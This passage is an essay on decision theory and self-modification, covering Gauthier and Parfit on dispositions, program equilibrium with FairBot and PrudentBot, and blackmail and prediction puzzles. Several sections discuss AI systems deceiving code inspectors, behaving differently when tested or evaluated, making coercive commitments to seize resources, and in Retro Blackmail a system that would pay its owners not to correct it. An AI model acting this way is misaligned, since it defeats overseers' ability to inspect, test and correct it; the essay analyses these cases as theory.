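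In *We Can See Inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) repeated the central parts of the experiment in three new studies and reanalysed data from two replications by other researchers. Taken together, the studies showed that people could predict one another's choices better than chance after a brief meeting, even though they knew the game was coming and had a reason to deceive. The basic finding therefore seems to hold, and it supports Frank's claim that people are translucent. But when keeping one's word requires a large sacrifice, people's predictions must be much better than chance for honesty to be advantageous.

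Gauthier later stopped claiming that people cannot deceive others. According to Parfit, he argued instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would probably outweigh the losses from keeping promises one could have broken. Parfit asks what those benefits could be if insincere promises work just as well. Peace of mind might be one, but he doubts it is enough.

### Parfit's threat-ignorer

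Suppose the sums favour changing, and the traveller becomes someone who pays. In town he hands over $1,000 that he could have kept. Gauthier says the traveller acts rationally. As Darwall (2022) describes the argument, Gauthier reasons that because people will often do better if they accept constrained maximisation as their theory of rational conduct, they should accept it, and it is also the correct theory. Parfit agrees that it can be rational to acquire a useful disposition, but denies that this makes it rational to act on the disposition.

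His main example concerns threats. Two transparent people live on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, since the bomber will see that threats no longer work on him. The would-be victim has good reason to think this is the best disposition for him, and he manages to acquire it. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If the threat-ignorer acts on his disposition, both will die.

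Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. This implies that refusing the coconut is rational, and Gauthier accepted the implication, writing "We are unmoved." He later required that one still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made one's life go better. Once the bomber makes his fatal threat, the threat-ignorer no longer has reason to believe this, so he may hand over the coconut.

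Parfit then changed the story so that being a threat-ignorer had already saved the man's life once. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so the revised view again tells him to refuse and die. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, so that giving in would no longer mean a life of slavery. He suggests that Gauthier could avoid this result by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. But the hitchhiker has already had his ride by the time he has to pay, and this third view gives him no reason to do so. The three versions compare as follows:

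| It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that ... | Fatal threat | Fatal threat, after the disposition once saved his life | Traveller in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| acquiring it would make one's life go better, judged at the time | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Pay |
| acquiring it did make one's life go better | Hand over the coconut | Refuse and die | Pay |
| having it now makes one's life go better | Hand over the coconut | Hand over the coconut | Keep the money |

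Parfit makes the same point about promises in general. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating an agreement, and it may still help them when the time comes to keep it, if they are then negotiating another. But some promises can be broken quickly and in secret, and it would be better for people to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break them. Gauthier wanted to show that keeping such promises is rational too, so accepting the third version would mean giving up that conclusion.

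He might reply that a truly trustworthy person cannot break her promise, and that it makes no sense to call an act irrational if she could not have avoided it. Parfit answers that if the man in the coconut example finds he cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut, the strength of his disposition may excuse him in some ways, but it does not make getting himself killed rational.

### Can a useful disposition make an act rational?

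Parfit's other example is a man who takes a drug to make himself irrational when a robber threatens his children. While the drug lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that the man's crazy acts are good for him, since they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore changes the example so that the robber has watched the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, but it still results from a disposition that is in the man's interests. On Gauthier's view the act is rational, even if the man does it because he believes it to be irrational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

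One of Gauthier's arguments was that people do better if they believe his view. He began from the self-interest theory, which judges acts by whether they are best for the agent, and argued that this theory implies we should adopt his view in its place. Shelly Kagan objected that the argument fails whether or not the self-interest theory is true. If it is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible. If it is false, its implications about what we should believe don't matter. Gauthier later argued for his view directly, but Parfit thinks that this version also confuses a useful belief with a true one. Gauthier imagines a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, and he agrees that those beliefs could be false. Parfit's example is the belief that an act can be rational only if one's name is Bertie and one is wearing a pink bow tie, which would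 be false even if the demon rewarded people for believing it.

Gauthier's second argument was about nuclear deterrence. A government may be able to prevent an attack only by really intending to retaliate, although retaliating after an attack would only cause more deaths. Gauthier held that if the policy is rational, the acts it requires cannot be irrational, since calling them irrational means saying that they should not be done. The philosopher David Lewis accepted that forming the intention could be rational, but denied that carrying it out would be. Parfit sides with Lewis. The policy requires the intention but not the retaliation, since nobody retaliates if deterrence succeeds. Similarly, the hitchhiker gets the ride because he is disposed to pay. Paying is an unwelcome effect of that disposition, and he can accept that things should be arranged so that he will pay, without accepting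 that paying is rational.

*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) describes Mark Vorobej's objection to the argument, which uses Gauthier's own standard that rational acts are those that come from the best disposition. Before an attack, the best disposition for the government is to retaliate, but after one it is not to. Retaliation is therefore irrational after an attack, and a government that can intend only rational acts could not have intended it beforehand. Gauthier can answer that the best kind of agent chooses a disposition once and then keeps to it. MacIntosh replies that this answer has the same weakness, because after an attack the best kind of agent to be is one who reconsiders. He thinks retaliation can still be rational, but only because the government should first have changed its preferences.

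This objection also affects the hitchhiker. In the desert, his best choice is a disposition to pay the driver. But if he chose again in town, he would choose not to pay, and a driver who can detect that he would choose again will leave him behind. The change therefore helps him only if it lasts after he reaches town.

Parfit's view implies, and he accepts, that rationality may require a person to make himself act irrationally later. He also allows that it may be harder to become disposed to do something if one believes it would be irrational. Someone who believes this might have to use drugs or hypnosis, which would raise the cost of changing, c. He could avoid this by believing Gauthier's view, although Parfit points out that it is hard to make oneself believe something merely because it would be useful.

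Gauthier must accept either that it can be rational to die over a coconut because ignoring threats once saved one's life, or that it can be rational to break a promise once the disposition to keep it is no longer useful. Whichever he accepts, both philosophers would tell a traveller who is still in the desert to become someone who pays, provided the driver can judge his sincerity well enough, and they would expect him to pay.

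## When the decision procedure will be inspected

A driver who reads faces, however well, sees only symptoms of how a traveller will decide. If the traveller is instead a computer program, and she can read all of it before she sets out, she can work out what it will do at the cash machine. She then believes every program that would pay and no program that would refuse, so q is 1 and p is 0. The condition for becoming sincere, (q − p)L > qk + c, reduces to L > k + c. An agent therefore gains by changing whenever the prize is worth more than the combined cost of keeping the promise and changing. For the hitchhiker, any change that costs less than $999,000 is worth making.

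Pretending fails because she can read whatever would make the program refuse to pay. Its author could add a comment stating that the program always keeps its word, but a competent reader would ignore the comment because it doesn't affect what the program does. He could write a program that decides to pay while it is in the desert and reconsiders in town, but she would find the instruction to reconsider.

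### Newcomb's problem as a programming task

Suppose that the agent in Newcomb's problem writes a program to choose between the boxes for her, and the predictor reads the program before deciding whether to put the million in the opaque box. As before, the predictor is right 99% of the time.

An agent who follows CDT compares what each program would cause. Her program influences the prediction, which is made later, so under CDT a one-boxing program is worth $990,000 and a two-boxing program $11,000, the same figures that EDT and FDT gave for the choice between the boxes. She therefore writes a one-boxing program, and would pay up to $979,000 for the chance to do so. One LessWrong commenter described this version to a few people who take both boxes in the original problem, and they said they would write a one-boxing program too.

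The program's writer still follows CDT. Once the predictor has filled the box, she would, if she could, edit the program to take both boxes and gain the extra $1,000. A predictor who knew she could do this would have to examine her as well as the program, and would predict that she would take both boxes. The program therefore helps her only if she cannot change it after the predictor has read it.

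If the agent is itself a program, it has to rewrite itself to become a one-boxer. A single exception in its code would satisfy the predictor, and that exception could delete itself once the program had taken the box.

### Programs that read each other

In a prisoner's dilemma between programs, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

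The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, calls it CliqueBot. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who expects to face CliqueBot gets 2 by submitting a copy of it and at most 1 by submitting anything else. A CDT player therefore submits a copy. Two selfish players can cooperate this way in a single round, without a reputation or a contract. They can also get stuck at 1 each, because defecting is the best response to a program that always defects.

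CliqueBot is fragile. If one player adds a harmless comment to the code, or writes it in another programming language, the two programs no longer match and both defect. A player might instead submit a program that runs the other one to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever finishes.

LaVictoire and colleagues avoid both problems with FairBot, a program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

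When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. This result is harder to predict, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that neither will find a proof and both will defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. Without a hint, all of them answered wrongly at first, as he had.

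### Why two FairBots cooperate

The proof depends on Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. Whenever such a system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.

This is surprising, because one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove that statement whatever P is. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If a system could prove that a proof of the hypothesis would make it true, the system could also prove the hypothesis, even if it were false. A reliable system therefore cannot vouch for its own proofs in general. But it can do so for some statements about FairBots, because of how they work:

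1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is a proof of P, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates. Each then cooperates, so P is true.
3. Step 2 relies only on the code of the two programs, so the proof system can go through the same reasoning. It can therefore prove that if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
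5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of S, then P." Suppose there were a proof of S. The system could check it and so prove that S has a proof. Combined with S, this would give a proof of P. By assumption, a proof of P makes P true. So if there is a proof of S, then P is true. This is S, so the system has proved S. It can now prove that S has a proof, and P follows.

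FairBots do not need to share any code to cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues show that they cooperate even if they are written in different languages or, within limits, use different proof systems.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore describe PrudentBot, which demands a second proof as well, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. Each program's payoff against each of the others is:

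| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An agent preparing for inspection should therefore not make itself cooperate unconditionally. Against a PrudentBot, an unconditional cooperator gets 0, while a FairBot gets 2.

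*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that gives others the benefit of the doubt by cooperating unless it can prove that they will defect. This program is FairBot with the two actions exchanged. The proof system treats the names of the actions alike, so every proof about FairBot has a mirror image of the same length. Two FairBots cooperate, so two of the mirrored programs defect. By the same symmetry, FairBot and the mirrored program must take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects, and the mirrored program cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked the proofs with a computer program called Lean.

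### Programs with limited computation

LaVictoire and colleagues work mainly with idealised agents that can tell whether a statement has a proof, however long. A real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch's FairBot considers only proofs with fewer than k characters. If k is too small for FairBot to find any proof, it defects against everyone, including other FairBots.

Step 2 above assumed that the programs will find a proof if one exists. This is false if the proof is longer than the limit, and a larger k does not obviously help. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. If the limit grows fast enough with k, the argument works for every k above some threshold, although the theorem does not specify the threshold. Two FairBots with high enough limits therefore cooperate after a finite search.

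He also extended the result to programs that different people wrote independently. Roughly speaking, he calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will, and searches through longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. Any two fair programs cooperate if their search limits are high enough.

Critch concludes that CDT does not adequately describe programs like these, partly because a program decides to cooperate only after the other program's access to its code has already given it the benefit of cooperating. A program that applied CDT while running would defect, because it would treat the other program's choice as fixed, and the other program could prove in advance that it would defect. But CDT has no difficulty when a player is choosing which program to submit, since that choice causally affects what the other program reads.

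### Language models as readers of code

An inspector can also learn what a program will do without a proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether large language models can do this by reading the code. The models read 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had hidden the programs' descriptive names and comments, and 84% when they had scrambled nearly all the names in the code. Models made more mistakes with programs that chose at random.

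In the previous section, conditional cooperators did better than defectors only if q/p was greater than 1 + 1/r, where r is the conditional cooperators' share of the population. If a reader of code were right 88% of the time about both kinds of program, q/p would be 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, and conditional cooperators would do better once they made up 16% of the population. The figures for human lie detection were too low for conditional cooperators to do better at any share. The comparison is rough, because nobody had written the 239 programs to fool a reader, but newer models can probably read code more accurately.

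Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. Over 10 stages, each model rewrote its program after seeing the program its opponent had submitted in the previous stage. The researchers told some models only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. Only the last group often wrote code that seemed designed mainly to mislead, and they did not score substantially more than their opponents. The models told not to deceive or exploit anyone lost some points to both other groups.

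This result is weaker evidence about inspection than it might seem, because the games had many rounds and deceivers also risked their reputations. After the first stage, the programs relied more on the opponent's past behavior and less on reading its code.

### Is this the code that will run?

All of this assumes that an agent runs the program it displays. A CDT player would like to display FairBot and then run a program that always defects. If the other player really runs FairBot, the CDT player gets 3 instead of 2.

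Suppose nobody can detect such a switch, so that each player can replace any program he submits with one that looks the same to his opponent but takes any action he likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibria in which neither player chooses a program at random then have exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game. A switch has no effect on what the opponent does, so each player may as well choose the best action for himself. In the prisoner's dilemma, both defect, so inspection achieves nothing, and an agent can gain by deceiving anyone who still trusts the program it displays.

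An imperfect check can deter cheating. Suppose the other program detects the switch and defects with probability v. Cheating is then worth v × 1 + (1 − v) × 3 = 3 − 2v, and honesty is worth 2, so honesty is better if v is more than one half. In the hitchhiker's case, switching could be a bad idea even if the driver had just over a 0.1% chance of noticing, because the hitchhiker would be risking $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

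Testing a program instead of reading it leaves a similar gap. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program can behave well on every input the tester tries and differently on all the others. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the program cannot tell them apart from the real situation. Duclaux and colleagues raise the same concern about AI systems that may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

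In a LessWrong discussion with Wei Dai, a commenter proposed using a hardware device to let one machine, X, prove to another, Y, what code it is running. Both machines watch the device being built, so Y knows that nobody has tampered with it, and X knows that it can only observe and is not, for example, a bomb. Y then gives the device to X, and the device observes X rewriting itself to run the agreed code. X returns the device, and Y learns what it observed.

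The witness would have to check both the rewriting and anything that could replace or alter the new code before the time came to act. If X had kept a copy of its old program and could put it back in control the next day, an accurate record of the rewriting would not show how X would act.

The procedure gives Y plenty of warning, which matters if X intends harm. Dai worried that an AI might prove to others that it had committed itself to starting a war unless they gave it 99% of their resources. A CDT agent could not change such a commitment once it was made, and might do best to comply. The other commenter answered that if X needs Y's help to prove anything, Y can make itself immune to threats before it hands over the device. Dai thought that a sufficiently powerful machine might not need help, because it could work out another machine's code by simulating the history of the universe up to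 the point where somebody built that machine. Others replied that physical randomness would prevent this, or that the machine would not know which of many possible histories was its own.

### Changing preferences or changing the theory

If the check is reliable, a CDT agent has good reason to change, but it could change several things. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks that it should change its preferences and go on choosing whatever best satisfies them. In *Preference's Progress* (1991), he applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. Before anyone assesses him, a player adopts the preferences that it would be best to have, judged by his original ones. He then cooperates or defects, whichever is best by his new preferences.

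The preferences have to be the right ones. It might seem enough to rank mutual cooperation above exploiting the other player. Suppose two people both do this, and value mutual cooperation at 40, exploiting the other at 30, mutual defection at 20 and being exploited at 10. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will cooperate, the options are worth:

- Cooperating: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25
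- Defecting: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25

Neither agent has a reason to prefer one option to the other. Each wants to cooperate if the other does, but MacIntosh argues that they can't work out from their preferences what the other will do.

MacIntosh therefore proposes preferences that depend on what the other person is like. The agent's first preference is to defect against anyone who will probably defect, and against anyone who cooperates or defects unconditionally. His second is for both players to cooperate. His third is to cooperate with anyone who shares his first two preferences. Two agents with these preferences have a reason to cooperate even if they choose in secret. They are much like PrudentBot, which also cooperates with its own kind and defects against unconditional cooperators. MacIntosh also avoids defining each person's preference by the other's, because if each merely preferred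 to cooperate provided that the other preferred it, neither would yet have a definite preference.

MacIntosh argues that a prisoner who wants a short sentence has reason to adopt a new preference only if having it will help him get one. He is responding to the suggestion that people who can choose their preferences might do better to choose ones that are easy to satisfy, such as an overwhelming desire to cooperate whatever happens. MacIntosh thinks this misunderstands the aim, because the prisoner is not trying to feel as satisfied as possible.

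The alternative is to keep the old preferences and adopt a new principle, such as cooperating with others who share it. MacIntosh objects that an agent who follows such a principle while still preferring to defect acts against his own preferences, which MacIntosh regards as the clearest kind of irrationality. An agent who cannot give the principle up may have had good reason to bind himself to it, but in MacIntosh's view his later act is still irrational. Gauthier would deny this. The inspector does not need to know who is right, as long as the agent will act as she expects.

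She does have a practical reason to care which kind of change the agent has made. An agent that still wants the extra payoff has a motive to drop its new principle once she has finished, so she must make sure it can't. An agent with new preferences, which MacIntosh describes as a "happy and willing" cooperator, has no such motive.

New preferences can also have unwanted effects elsewhere. A traveller whose guilt makes him pay the driver will also keep other promises that he could have broken unnoticed, and so lose what he would have gained by breaking them. He could reduce these losses with a narrower preference, such as one for paying drivers who rescue him from deserts, but he might then need another change for the next problem. For trustworthiness, dankane also suggested changing values instead of decision theory, because he thought people show their values in how they talk.

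Sometimes what an agent must change depends on what the inspector rewards. New preferences are useless if she will pay only agents that do not follow CDT, and a new decision theory is useless if she rewards agents for what they value. MacIntosh imagines people who cooperate only with those who have changed their dispositions and not their preferences. He accepts that someone who met them would have to change his dispositions too, if he could.

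An agent that already follows FDT does not need to prepare for Newcomb's predictor, because it takes one box anyway and the predictor would find a one-boxer whenever she looked. Even a random choice comes from a fixed procedure. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) points out that a procedure that determines that a coin toss is best returns that instruction every time it is given the same problem.

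CDT can produce the same choice, but only if the agent changes before the inspection. Even then, the agent has no reason under CDT to become an FDT agent in general. It only needs to change how it will act in situations that a future inspection can still affect.

### When a change helps

A change helps only if it comes before the inspection. Suppose the predictor has already inspected a two-boxer and left the opaque box empty. If the agent now turns itself into a one-boxer, it leaves with nothing instead of $1,000. The same is true if the predictor has not yet made her prediction but will base it on a copy of the program from before the change.

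The change must also last until the agent acts, but it can end after that. The drug in Parfit's robber case wears off, which is fine if the robber has left by then. A traveller could likewise become a person who pays drivers and change back after leaving the cash machine. But if he could change back while still on the road, an accurate reader would see whether he was going to.

An agent can influence an inspector by changing itself only if she can read the part that changed. If she knows what CDT and FDT each recommend but cannot tell which one the agent will follow, her prediction will be the same either way, so switching from CDT to FDT to influence her would be pointless. Her own choice must also depend on what she sees. A player facing a program that always defects gains nothing by becoming a FairBot, because that program ignores the code it receives.

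Even a change that meets all these conditions may not be worth making. In *algorithm dependent problems with self modification*, a LessWrong post, a child is an agent that can rewrite itself. Its mother offers to pay for its lunch if it makes itself so repelled by eating animals that it turns vegetarian. She can tell when it is lying, so it cannot just claim to have changed. It could make the change before she pays, and she would see that it was real. But it would rather keep eating meat than get a free lunch, so it declines.

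## When the inspection came first

An agent may not find out that others want to predict it until one of them has copied its program. If it follows CDT and can rewrite itself, it will prepare for future inspections, but not in the same way for predictions based on the copy, even if the predictor can work out from the copy how the agent is about to rewrite itself.

### Son of CDT

The Arbital page *Son of CDT* describes the successor that a CDT agent would design if it expected that successor to face Newcomb's problem. An agent that rewrites itself is in the same position as one designing a successor.

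Yudkowsky's example is a CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7 p.m. One predictor reads its program at 6:59 and another at 7:01. Each decides at 7:30 whether to put $1,000,000 in an opaque box, and each is right 99% of the time. The 6:59 predictor is this accurate because she can tell from the old program what the agent will write at 7.

At 7 p.m. the agent compares possible new programs by what they would cause. The 7:01 predictor will read whatever it writes, so with her a one-boxing program does better, as it did when an agent wrote a program to choose between the boxes. The 6:59 predictor has already read the old program, so CDT treats her decision as fixed and favours taking both boxes by $1,000. The agent therefore writes a program that treats the two predictors differently:

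| Predictor read the program at | New program takes | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 6:59 | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| 7:01 | One box | $990,000 |

The 6:59 predictor foresees that the new program will take both of her boxes, so she usually leaves the opaque one empty. If the agent had been going to write a program that always takes one box, the predictor would have foreseen that too, and the program would have averaged $990,000 with her as well.

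The agent would write a special rule for early predictors if doing so were free, because by CDT's reckoning the rule is worth $1,000 each time it applies. But suppose the agent could only choose between staying as it was and adopting FDT without exceptions. FDT would gain it $979,000 with each late predictor and, by CDT's reckoning, lose it $1,000 with each early one. It would therefore adopt FDT unless it expected to meet more than 979 early predictors for every late one. The early predictors would foresee this and fill their boxes, so the agent would end up richer than if it had been able to write the special rule.

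Whether the agent's decision affects a predictor depends on where she gets her information. A decision at 7 has no effect on a predictor who works at midnight from a copy made at 6:59. It does affect her if she also watches how the new program behaves, even if she learns nothing she couldn't have worked out from the copy. According to Arbital, any further agents that Son of CDT creates will treat the same moment as the dividing line.

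The name describes only some of the kinds of agent that a CDT agent might become. If it expected people to reward agents for choosing the alphabetically first option, CDT would recommend becoming an agent that chose that way.

### The copying case

Soares and Fallenstein's agent that is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy does better by making itself cooperate before the copying. In a longer version of the case, Soares and Fallenstein give it another chance afterwards:

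1. The agent can rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. The agent and the copy can each rewrite themselves.
4. They play the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

CDT recommends the change at step 1, but suppose the agent misses this chance. At step 3 the agent takes the copy's behaviour as fixed, so remaining a defector is better by 1 whatever the copy does. Both decline to change for this reason, and they get 1 each.

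The agent wants the same thing and considers the same change at both steps, but its decision causes the copy to cooperate at step 1 and not at step 3. The change at step 1 must therefore also control what the agent does at step 3. If the agent only stored a plan to cooperate and still used CDT to decide on later rewrites, both programs would delete the plan.

Soares and Fallenstein accept that CDT would give good advice to a programmer who could rewrite one of the two programs after the copying. He should make it defect, because his decision doesn't change the other program. The agent at step 3 reasons as though it were in the programmer's position. But the copy is making the same decision in the same way, so if the agent changes itself, the copy changes too.

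### Retro Blackmail

In the copying case, the agent can blame itself for missing its first chance to self-modify, but in the Retro Blackmail problem, also from Soares and Fallenstein, CDT would never tell it to do so.

An AI system has become rich on the stock market. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has a copy of its original source code, and he can perfectly predict any program whose source code he has. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He is risk-averse, so he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. Even someone indifferent to risk would release it only if he thought the chance of payment was above 60%, since he gains $100 million if the system pays and loses $150 million if it doesn't.

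The system knows all this. After the researcher has obtained the old code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay. He knows it can do this and accounts for it in his prediction.

Once the virus is out, a CDT system pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. Its possible losses, in millions of dollars, are:

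| | Researcher releases the virus | Researcher does not |
|---|---|---|
| System stays as it is and would pay | 100 | 0 |
| System rewrites itself and would refuse | 150 | 0 |

Let b be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. His decision depends on what he infers from the old code, and the system can no longer change that code, so CDT treats b as fixed. The system would then increase its expected loss by b × $50 million if it rewrote itself, and would gain nothing.

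Soares and Fallenstein explain the reasoning by considering the instance of the program that the researcher has in mind. If that instance changes itself so that it will refuse to pay, the researcher won't release the virus, and it doesn't matter what the real system does. He will release the virus if that instance doesn't change itself, and then the real system needs to be able to pay. CDT therefore advises against the change in either case.

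The researcher can work out from the old code that the system will decline to change and will pay, so he releases the virus. The system can foresee this, which makes b equal to 1. Soares and Fallenstein say that if its owners were about to install the change anyway, the system would be willing to pay them $49 million not to. Adding the $100 million for the researcher brings the total to $149 million, which is less than the $150 million it would expect to lose as a refuser. If it thought there was only a 50% chance of blackmail, it would pay its owners up to $25 million. Yet a system that welcomed the change would have lost nothing, because the researcher would have left it alone.

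Rewriting itself earlier doesn't help the system as long as the researcher will use the original code. Even years before he gets that code, the system would decline to rewrite itself, because changing its current program doesn't alter the archived one. The programmer who wrote the original could have prevented the blackmail. Even if he followed CDT, he would have had reason to write a program that refused to give in to blackmail, because the researcher would later read whatever he wrote.

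Soares and Fallenstein argue that this is why designers cannot give a system a poor decision theory and rely on the system to correct it later. A CDT system will correct some of its faults but resist correcting this one.

### If the blackmailer looks again

The advice reverses if the researcher ignores the old code and examines the system as it is now. If the system then made itself refuse, that would cause him to keep the virus to himself. The system would lose nothing instead of $100 million, so CDT would recommend the change at any price below $100 million.

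The system may not know whether he will examine its current program or rely on the old code. Let w be the probability that he examines the current program, and suppose the system expects him to release the virus if he relies on the old code. Its expected loss is then (1 − w) × $150 million if it becomes a refuser and $100 million if it remains a payer, so becoming a refuser is better if w is more than one third.

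The researcher can do this calculation too. If w is above one third, he can tell from the old code that the system will change, so he doesn't release the virus even when he doesn't look. If w is lower but not zero, the system's expectation about his prediction can be self-fulfilling either way. If it expects him to predict that it will pay, it remains a system that pays. If it expects him to predict that it will change, then changing does it no harm when he relies on the old code and protects it when he looks, so it changes.

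A blackmailer who has the system's old code therefore does best if the system is sure that he won't look at anything newer. The system has an incentive to send him proof that it has changed, because its decision would causally affect his if he were certain to read the message. But he has good reason not to open it.

### Advice that changes with time

Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce (in a 2015 conversation), accept that CDT gives inconsistent advice over time and consider this rational. One argument for this view is that good advice often changes when an opportunity passes. A homeowner should buy fire insurance before a fire and not after it, even though her goals are the same. Similarly, an agent might have good reason to bind itself to one-boxing while this can still affect the prediction, and to take both boxes once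 it cannot.

Burgess, in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, notes a similarity with the toxin puzzle, a thought experiment by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make her ill for a day. She will receive the money before it is time to drink, and she can keep it even if she doesn't drink. She has an excellent reason to form the intention tonight but no reason to carry it out tomorrow.

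One can also deny that an agent that binds itself is inconsistent. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. He uses "commit" to mean turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. The future self then decides nothing, so there is no later choice that could be irrational by CDT's standards.

This defence may have a weakness. The simplest argument for two-boxing relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know of a specific alternative that would leave you better off. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses an argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices. He presents cases in which CDT appears to violate principles of this kind. If he is right, causal decision theorists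 cannot dismiss consistency over time without weakening their case for taking both boxes.

The comparison with insurance also fits Retro Blackmail badly. People who try to insure a house after it has burned down do no better than people who don't try, but systems that would accept the change even after the researcher has their code never receive his demand. A causal decision theorist can answer that these systems were lucky to start with the code they had, and that a system with worse code cannot improve its position by imitating them. That may be a good defence of the rationality of the system with worse code, but that system still loses $100 million.

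### An agent that may be the simulation

Another reply tries to save the money while keeping CDT. If the predictor runs a simulation of the agent, and the simulation cannot tell that it is one, the agent should not be sure that it is the real agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explain how this works in Newcomb's problem. If the agent is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, which is worth $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box loses $1,000. With a 50% chance of each, one-boxing is better by:

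0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

A CDT agent therefore takes one box, even if it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is only about 0.1%.

The probabilities are harder to assign when the predictor is less accurate. Suppose she tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. If it lands heads, she fills the box at random. She is then right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about such cases, as they do about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and does not remember any earlier waking. "Halfers" would say the agent has a 1/4 chance of being in a simulation, because the coin is fair and the agent faces the boxes however it lands. "Thirders" would say 1/3, because they give more weight to the outcome with more copies of the agent. One-boxing is better either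 way, by $249,250 on the first figure and by about $332,667 on the second.

The same reasoning applies to Retro Blackmail if the researcher predicts the system by running its old code. Suppose the system is deciding whether to make itself refuse to pay, and expects its counterpart to stay as it is. If it is the simulation, changing will stop the researcher from releasing the virus and save the real system $100 million. If it is the real system, changing will cost it $50 million. If the two are equally likely, changing is better by $25 million on average, and it is better whenever the chance of being the simulation is above one third.

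The calculation is the same once a demand for money has arrived, so the system has a causal reason to refuse even if it has not rewritten itself. A system that is certain it will refuse can also conclude that the demand is part of a simulation, because a perfect predictor would never release the virus against it.

This reply assumes that a simulated system would care about what happens to the real one, and that the real system can't tell that it is real. A system that cared only about what happened to it inside the simulation would have no reason to protect anyone else's money. The second assumption is harder to satisfy if the researcher has only the original code. The system may remember years of trades that he knows nothing about, and if it is confident that he couldn't have made up such memories, it can rule out being his simulation, in which case CDT tells it to pay.

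### Predictors who do not simulate

A predictor can also reach her conclusion without running the system. The researcher might prove from the old code that the system will pay, just as FairBot searches for a proof that another program will cooperate. Critch observes that one FairBot's action has no causal effect on the other's, even though their choices are linked. A CDT agent facing an opponent that relies on proof cannot suppose that it is inside a simulation, because there may not be one.

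Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway. On their view, whether an agent should think it might be some other entity depends only on how that entity behaves or functions. If the agent believes that a prediction will always match its own choice, it should perhaps treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself. This is harder to accept than the original reply, because a person who might be in a simulation is only unsure where she is, while it is unclear what it would mean for her to wonder whether she is a proof in someone's notebook.

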